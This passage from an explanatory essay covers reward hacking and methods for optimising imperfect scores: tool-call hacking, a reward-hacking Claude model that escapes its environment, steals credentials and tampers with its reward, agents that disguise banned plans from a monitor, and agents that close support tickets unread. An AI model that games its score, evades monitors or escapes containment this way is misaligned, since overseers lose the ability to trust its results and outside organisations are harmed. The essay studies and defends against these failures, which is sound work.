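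A limit on length probably explains more. The reward rose with length up to about 308 words, but the model could write at most 256 tokens, which is too few for that many words. Average length grew from 136 tokens early in training to the full 256. The prompt asked for the answer on the last line, so a response that filled the limit was cut off before its answer. Sahoo and Shenk point out that they cannot distinguish this from a learned preference for not committing with their data, but could by running the trained model with a higher limit. Length had the smallest weight of the three features, but it changed most relative to its normal variation and seems to have caused most of the damage.

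The case also shows that the size of the loss depends on how the true objective is measured. Sahoo and Shenk scored a right answer +1, a wrong one −1 and no answer 0. On the figures above, the average was 0.50 − 0.40 = 0.10 before training and about 0.07 − 0.04 = 0.03 afterwards. The loss is small by this measure because the model also gave far fewer wrong answers. A lawyer who wants to avoid bad advice might accept that, but the model would be useless to one who needs an answer.

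A check on the form of citations would only test another surface feature. Every case name that the researchers extracted from the trained model's responses passed a plausibility check, but only a search in a database of real cases could establish whether the cases exist.

### Tool calls for credit

Research agents, which search the web and databases before they answer, can produce a similar display of work. Ma and colleagues describe the usual training reward as

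R = λ·R_format + (1 − λ)·R_answer

where R_format rewards tool calls in the proper form, R_answer rewards a correct answer, and λ sets the balance between them. Nothing in this sum measures whether the agent used what the tools returned. An agent that already knows the answer can run a search, ignore the results and collect the full reward.

Ma and colleagues call this tool-call hacking and describe two signs of it. One is that changing the search results in a meaningful way leaves the agent's reasoning and answer unchanged. The other is that the agent comes to rely on one or two tools whatever the question. They measure this with normalised entropy,

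H = −Σ p_i·log p_i / log K

where p_i is the share of calls that go to tool i and K is the number of tools. With four tools in equal use, H is 1. If one tool gets 90% of the calls and the others share the rest, H is about 0.31, and if one gets all of them, H is 0. In an existing research agent called DeepResearcher, H fell as training went on.

A low value of H is weak evidence by itself, since one tool may be the best for most questions. H is in effect a balance term, so an agent could raise it by calling every tool in turn without reading anything. Altering the tools' results is a much better test because it checks whether they affect the answer.

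Their remedy rewards that effect directly. After each search, the agent must state whether the results helped and cite the ones it used. The training program then damages the evidence the agent called helpful and rewards the agent for any drop in its confidence that the evidence helps. A drop from 0.9 to 0.4 gives a reward of 0.5, and no change gives 0. Rewarding citations alone would have encouraged a new form of the legal model's trick.

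Whether it is reward hacking for an agent to answer from memory and search only for show depends on what the user wants. The answers are correct, so a user who wants only correct answers loses only the cost of the calls, but one who wants answers based on evidence has been misled. Mellgren and colleagues were misled in much the same way when their model solved its problems in prose and used Prolog for show. The risk grows when the agent's memory is out of date, because it will then give a wrong answer even though its searches returned the right evidence.

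### Whether reward hacking spreads

A legal model that pads its responses is a nuisance. The larger worry is that a model rewarded for cheating in training might learn to misbehave more generally, even where the score has no particular flaw.

*Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* found that training models on minor reward hacks made them more willing to hack in more harmful scenarios. It graded scenarios by how much harm the hack would do, from sending a few people an unauthorised notification to offences as serious as murder.

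The strength of the effect varies by model. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* trained GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen3 32B on examples of exploits and tested them on 13 new types. When the prompt asked them to look for exploits, both found about 35%. Without that request, GPT-OSS 20B still used an exploit in about 25% of cases, but Qwen3 32B did so in fewer than 5%.

In July 2026, as Faisal recounts, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their closed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved message board while looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer. In August, Qi, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) asked in *Training a misaligned reward seeker* whether cheating in training could produce an agent that behaves like this. They trained a large Claude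 model on 80 of Anthropic's real training environments that they knew to be open to reward hacking, and called the result Hacker-Opus.

In simulations of the July attack and similar incidents, Hacker-Opus broke out of its test environment, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. It continued in one case after describing the target as real, and in another after reading notes by an earlier agent that had stopped for ethical reasons. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward, and gave dangerous advice about weapons when it seemed that a grader would reward it. The model it was trained from never made an unauthorised attack.

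That comparison makes reward hacking a plausible cause, but by itself it cannot separate the effect of cheating from that of the large amount of additional reinforcement learning. Qi and colleagues call their conclusion about the real incidents tentative. They think the training plausibly shows what could happen if a developer made no effort to prevent hacking. Anthropic does not train its normal models this way.

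In the same experiment, Hacker-Opus appeared aligned in tests with no clear grader, or where bad behaviour would not have earned a high reward. The researchers found no sign that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or gain reward beyond the current task. Its written reasoning focused heavily on the grader and the score. The simplest interpretation is that the model learned to pursue a high score by almost any means whenever it saw the opportunity, without acquiring broader harmful aims.

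This would be moderately good news for most chatbot users, but less so for anyone who steers an agent with a composite score, because such an agent nearly always has a clear grader, often with the formula in its prompt. Ordinary tests of a model's behaviour might not reveal the problem, since Qi and colleagues found it very hard to tell from such tests that Hacker-Opus was misaligned.

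## Using a score without maximising it

A designer who cannot write a perfect score can still choose how hard an agent optimises an imperfect one and how much depends on it. The agent can stop early, choose at random among good options or prepare for the worst plausible objective, and the designer can withhold some measures from the optimiser. All these methods need some information about the true objective, but they differ in how much they need and in what happens when that information is wrong.

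### Neth's three responses

Neth considers three ways to avoid the harm of maximising a proxy. One is to write no score and require only that the agent's preferences obey the axioms of rational choice, such as transitivity. An agent with such preferences acts as if it were maximising some utility function, but the axioms don't limit what that function values. For example, a support agent that always prefers more closed tickets to fewer, whether or not it has read them, can satisfy every axiom. Having the agent learn the designer's preferences is no easier than writing a score, because learning them fully amounts to learning the true utility function.

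Another response is to keep changing the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proposed a precise way to do this, which starts by calculating, for each feature, how much true value would increase if that feature received slightly more of the available resources. The proxy then counts only the features with the highest and lowest results, while the others stay fixed.

In their content recommender, the squares of four features can add up to at most 100, and the true value is the sum of the features. Suppose revenue and engagement are at 7 and diversity and well-being are at 1, for a true value of 16. A little more resource adds seven times as much value through well-being as through revenue. Maximising the sum of revenue and well-being brings both to 5 and the true value to 18. Doing the same with engagement and diversity brings the true value to 20, the maximum. However, every step requires measuring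 the neglected features and knowing what they are worth. Neth objects that a designer who could do that would hardly need a proxy.

In Neth's third response, "chill optimization", the designer optimises the best available proxy, stops when things get worse overall, and then looks for a better proxy. This requires less knowledge, since the designer needs to know only whether true value is rising or falling, but the agent must also let people switch it off. It can't guarantee an improvement, because true value may fall from the start. Even the direction can be hard to judge. Customers whose tickets the agent closed unread may wait a week before they complain, and a rise in complaints may come from a new billing fault.

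### A rule for stopping early

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a rule for when to stop training that does not require monitoring the true objective. The rule uses the geometry behind the theorem on hackable pairs, in which each policy is a point given by its visit counts and each reward function is a direction. The designer supplies θ, the largest possible angle between the directions of the true reward and the proxy.

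Training first moves straight in the proxy's direction. When it reaches the boundary of the possible policies, it has to turn and follow the boundary, so each step gains less proxy reward than before. If a step is at an angle φ to the proxy's direction, it is at most φ + θ away from the true reward's direction. The true reward can fall only if that total exceeds 90°. Training should therefore stop when

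proxy gain per unit of distance < sin θ × the gain from a step straight along the proxy's direction

If θ is 30°, training stops once a step gains less than half as much as a step straight ahead would.

As long as θ is large enough, the true reward never falls before training stops. The rule is very cautious because it guarantees this for every possible true reward within the angle. Karwowski and colleagues tested it in small simulated environments, with 30,400 combinations of environment, proxy and settings. Without the rule, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases. The rule prevented all of these falls, but stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. In the other four-fifths of cases there was no fall to prevent, so stopping early could only lose reward.

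If θ is too large, training stops too early. If θ is too small, the result can be as bad as with no rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from expert judgements, so the rule still needs evidence about the true objective, as does finding the hacking threshold in best-of-n sampling. The rule also needs the policy's visit counts. Estimating these takes a lot of computation in large environments and is probably impractical for most language model agents.

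### Choosing at random from the top tenth

Quantilisation limits optimisation in a different way. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), developed the idea, and MIRI's announcement *New paper* (2015) summarises it. A quantiliser starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as those a person would probably take. It ranks the actions by score and picks one at random from the top share q, in proportion to each action's probability in the original distribution.

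Discarding the rest makes the remaining actions 1/q times as likely as before. With a q of 10%, no action becomes more than ten times as likely, so the expected harm of any kind is also at most ten times what it would be under the trusted distribution.

Suppose the trusted distribution is the behaviour of the support desk's staff, who close a batch of tickets unread in one shift out of every 1,000. Suppose also that scores are normally distributed and that these shifts score highest.

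| Rule | Average score, in standard deviations above the staff's | Chance of empty closure |
|---|---|---|
| Imitate the staff | 0 | 0.1% |
| Random choice from the top 10% | 1.75 | 1% |
| Random choice from the top 1% | 2.67 | 10% |
| Random choice from the top 0.1% | 3.37 | 100% |

Each step down the table from the top 10% multiplies the risk by ten but adds less than one standard deviation to the score, so most of the benefit comes from mild selection. Best-of-10 sampling also limits the increase in risk to tenfold, but its average score is lower, at 1.54. According to MIRI, quantilisation is the best strategy among those that limit expected harm in this way.

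*Embedded Agency* compares the method to taking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it, where the pick is probably safe even though nobody has checked that apple. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) analyses an agent that explores and then settles at random on one of the states with a high observed reward. The agent loses little on average if few states have a corrupted reward. Choosing at random helps because corrupted states tend to be the ones a maximiser would seek out. If the corruption were scattered at random, choosing at random would not help.

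How well the tenfold limit protects against harm depends on the distribution it starts from. If the designer used the support agent's own behaviour, and the agent used empty closure in one run out of twenty, those runs could make up half of the top 10%. The limit also applies only to a single choice, so an agent that quantilises three steps separately can make a harmful sequence 10 × 10 × 10, or 1,000, times more likely. Ranking complete runs avoids this, but choosing from the best ten of 100 runs requires completing all 100. How to train a model to be a quantiliser is an open problem, according to a comment in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation.

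Some critics doubt that milder optimisation removes dangerous incentives. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) links power-seeking to decision rules that can be redirected by changing their objective, and it includes quantilisation among them. The version it analyses gives every option the same initial probability. The worry is weaker if the trusted distribution consists of human behaviour in which seizing resources is very rare, because quantilisation still limits how much more likely any action can become.

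### Aiming for a target value

A quantiliser still ranks actions by a proxy. *Aspiration-based, non-maximizing AI agent designs* argues for avoiding utility functions altogether, since there may be no objective function that would make a powerful AI behave morally. An aspiration-based agent tries to reach a target value and has no reason to exceed it. Suppose its target is to resolve 60 tickets on average. If one plan would resolve 40 and another 80, it can choose between them by tossing a coin, and it need not search for a plan that would resolve 200.

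However, the target does not determine how the agent reaches it. If the designer sets the target at 0.36, the support-desk score for full work, the agent could choose empty closure 27% of the time and do nothing the other 73%. Its average score would be 0.36, but it would never solve a customer's problem. The designer therefore needs further criteria for choosing among plans that reach the target, and those criteria can be flawed too.

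Another objection is that an agent with a modest goal can still come into conflict with people. If they might switch it off before it reaches its target, it has a reason to stop them. Aiming for an average score, unlike aiming for a target range, removes the incentive to make success ever more certain. But the agent still has a reason to resist interference that would bring the average below the target.

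MIRI discusses the related objection that any agent seeking only a good enough result might build a maximiser to get it. A quantiliser would be unlikely to do so if building a maximiser is rare in its trusted distribution.

### Preparing for the worst plausible objective

A designer who is unsure of the true objective can train the agent to do as well as possible under the worst candidate. Liu, Sun and Zheng do this in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*. Their candidates are all the reward functions that have a correlation r with the proxy under the base policy. For any new policy, the gain in true reward over the base policy is at least

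r·P − √(1 − r²)·√(χ² − P²)

P is the gain in proxy reward in standard deviations, and χ² measures how unusual the new behaviour is, as in the bound of Laidlaw and colleagues. In the earlier example, with r at 0.8, P at 1 and χ² at 1.44, the guaranteed gain is 0.40, compared with 0.35 from the earlier formula. Training maximises this guaranteed gain. If staff never close tickets unread, no correlation limits how bad it might be for the agent to do so, so the method has to avoid it.

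The researchers compared their method with the χ² penalty of Laidlaw and colleagues. The worst-case figures are in standard deviations under the base policy, which scores 0. They exclude behaviour that the base policy never produces. Higher figures are better throughout.

| Environment | True reward: base policy | True reward: χ² penalty | True reward: worst-case training | Worst case: χ² penalty | Worst case: worst-case training |
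|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.01 | −12.84 | −11.01 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Insulin doses (thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.51 | −1.37 |
| Language model answers | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.84 | −0.10 |

Worst-case training improved the worst-case score in all five environments, and its true reward was always higher than the base policy's. In three of the environments, though, its true reward was lower than with the χ² penalty. Every worst-case score was also still below 0, the score the base policy would have received without further training. Training therefore did not find the policy with the best worst-case score, and its guarantee does not rule out harm.

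A second version assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. When the candidates used only features in the proxy, its worst case was 0.20 in the traffic simulation and 0.65 in the pandemic one, so it guaranteed an improvement. When the candidates could include features of the true reward that the proxy left out, such as commuting time, the worst cases fell to −0.12 and −0.17. As with inverse reward design, the candidates have to include something close to the true objective.

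Performance also depends heavily on the assumed correlation, r. In the traffic simulation, the main method beat the base policy when r was 0.3 or 0.4 but did worse at 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. Liu and colleagues chose r without using the true reward by taking the value with the best worst-case result. But r also determines which cases count as possible, so worst-case results at different values are hard to compare. They recommend starting with a moderate value when the correlation is unknown.

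### Several scores at once

An ensemble takes the average or the minimum of several scores that serve the same purpose. Exploiting a flaw in one score then raises the combined score less, as long as the other scores do not share the flaw.

The earlier example of picking the best of 100 runs shows how much depends on that condition. With one score, whose error varied as much as the true value did, the expected true value of the selected run was 1.77. Averaging ten such scores with unrelated errors raises it to 2.39, close to the 2.51 that a perfect score would give. If half of each score's error variance is common to all ten, the average gives only 2.02. Adding more scores of this kind can't raise that above 2.05, because averaging doesn't reduce the error they share.

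Ten language model judges that all read the support agent's closing report would share a large error, because none of them can check whether the refund arrived. Taking the lowest score would not help if all ten score the report highly. A payment record would probably add more than nine more judges. Neth makes the general point that even a set of proxies can miss features that nobody can measure.

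Liu and colleagues also tried an ensemble in the experiment on language model answers. It reached a true reward of 16.12, slightly above the base policy's 15.97 but below both methods in the table. This is only one test, and an ensemble can also be combined with worst-case training by supplying its proxy.

### Measures that the optimiser never sees

A held-out measure assesses the same goal as the score but is not used in optimisation. If the score rises and the held-out measure does not, the improvement is probably specific to the score.

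*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) offers unusually detailed evidence. Its automated researchers are agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent proposes a way to train a fault such as deception or sycophancy out of a small model, trains the model for about 30 minutes, sees the score and tries again. The score is a composite of three to five benchmarks. Each benchmark contributes the fraction of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect result that the method closed, and the score is the geometric mean of these fractions. A method therefore scores zero if at least one benchmark doesn't improve. The operating system blocks the agents from accessing the held-out benchmark.

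For all ten faults, the method with the highest score also beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. So a composite score can remain useful under heavy optimisation, at least when its parts measure a fault in several ways and other checks support it.

This failed when there was less variety. One team of agents optimised against a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing. The team's best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, but −11.9% and 2.0% on two related benchmarks the team had not used, so the trained model got worse on the first of these. Three teams that each optimised against one jailbreak benchmark also improved on their own benchmark, but showed almost no average change on the others.

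Chen and colleagues also took methods from different points in the ranking and tested them in an independent audit, in which another model held conversations designed to bring out the fault. Audit scores run from 1 to 10, and lower is safer.

| Method, by rank on the composite score | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
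| Around the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Best | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Nearly all the improvement came in the lower half of the ranking. Above the middle, the composite score kept rising while the audit score hardly changed. With four methods per fault, the researchers can't tell whether the gains had stopped or only slowed. Still, a designer with such an audit could see that further optimisation was achieving little, which the composite score alone would not show.

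A held-out measure stops being independent once people use it to choose between candidates. For two later tests, Chen and colleagues picked the leading method with the best held-out result. They point out that the held-out benchmark was a validation set for this choice, and that the real test was the audit, which had influenced no selection. A team that tries fifty versions of an agent and keeps the one with the best held-out result is optimising for that result. It then needs another measure, and good ones are hard to find. A held-out measure can also miss the same failures as the score. If both count closed tickets, but on different days, an agent that closes tickets without resolving them will do well on both.

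### Alarms and targets

A score can also work as an alarm that prompts someone to investigate unusual readings. An alarm does not have to rank good behaviour correctly, so even a score that would be a terrible target can be useful this way. On the support desk, full work scores 0.36. A run that scores 0.66 with a twentieth of the token budget is therefore a good reason to read some of the tickets, though it would look like a great success if the score were a target.

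The alarm has no effect unless someone checks the runs it flags, which takes time. Suppose ten runs in 1,000 are empty closures, and the alarm flags nine of them along with 5% of the other 990. Someone then has to check about 58 runs to find nine real cases.

An alarm becomes a target when something depends on it not going off. This happens most directly when the alarm is part of the training reward, but selection has the same effect. Suppose a developer has 100 versions of the support agent, of which 80 work honestly and 20 close tickets unread. The alarm catches 18 of the 20, and the developer discards those, leaving 82 versions, two of them bad. If the developer then deploys the version with the highest score, it is certain to be one of those two, because closing tickets unread scores higher than honest work. The alarm will not go off, because the developer has kept only versions that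 do not trigger it.

Nobody in this example intended to evade the alarm, and the agents need not have known about it. The same can happen with the Goal Drift Index. It serves as an alarm as long as it is only used to halt a run. But a developer who keeps the model versions that never trigger it will favour models that leave their first answers unchanged, whether or not those answers are right.

The automated researchers had to pass several checks of this kind. One rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, but its margin of error allowed a benchmark result to fall by roughly 11 to 13 points without the method being rejected. With the reported methods for all ten faults, the model became worse at following precise instructions, in five cases by 9.5 to 12 points. Chen and colleagues conclude that the check rules out a collapse in abilities but does not show that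 they are unchanged.

In a larger experiment, agents trained a 32-billion-parameter model against ten faults at once, and a check rejected versions that refused too many harmless requests. The highest-scoring version reached 48.02 but failed the check. The best version that passed scored 21.61, and selection had pushed its refusals right up to the limit. This did limited harm because the check measured refusals fairly directly. With a less direct check, the search could have found versions that passed and still refused too often.

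Agents can also deliberately try to evade a check. Before any training, a monitor read each proposed method's code and rejected forbidden shortcuts. A later review of 1,601 methods found 39 cases of cheating. In eight of them, the agent had tried to disguise a banned plan from the monitor. None of the eight ranked near the top. But the researchers note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more reward-seeking agent could manipulate the evaluation itself.

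People can game an alarm too. If a manager judges teams by how rarely their agents set off an alarm, the easiest way for a team to improve its result is to raise the threshold or exclude awkward cases. If a team edits a prompt until the alarm stops, it needs another check, one it didn't use during the repair, to find out whether the fault has gone. For example, it could read a fresh random sample of tickets and ask those customers whether their problems were solved.
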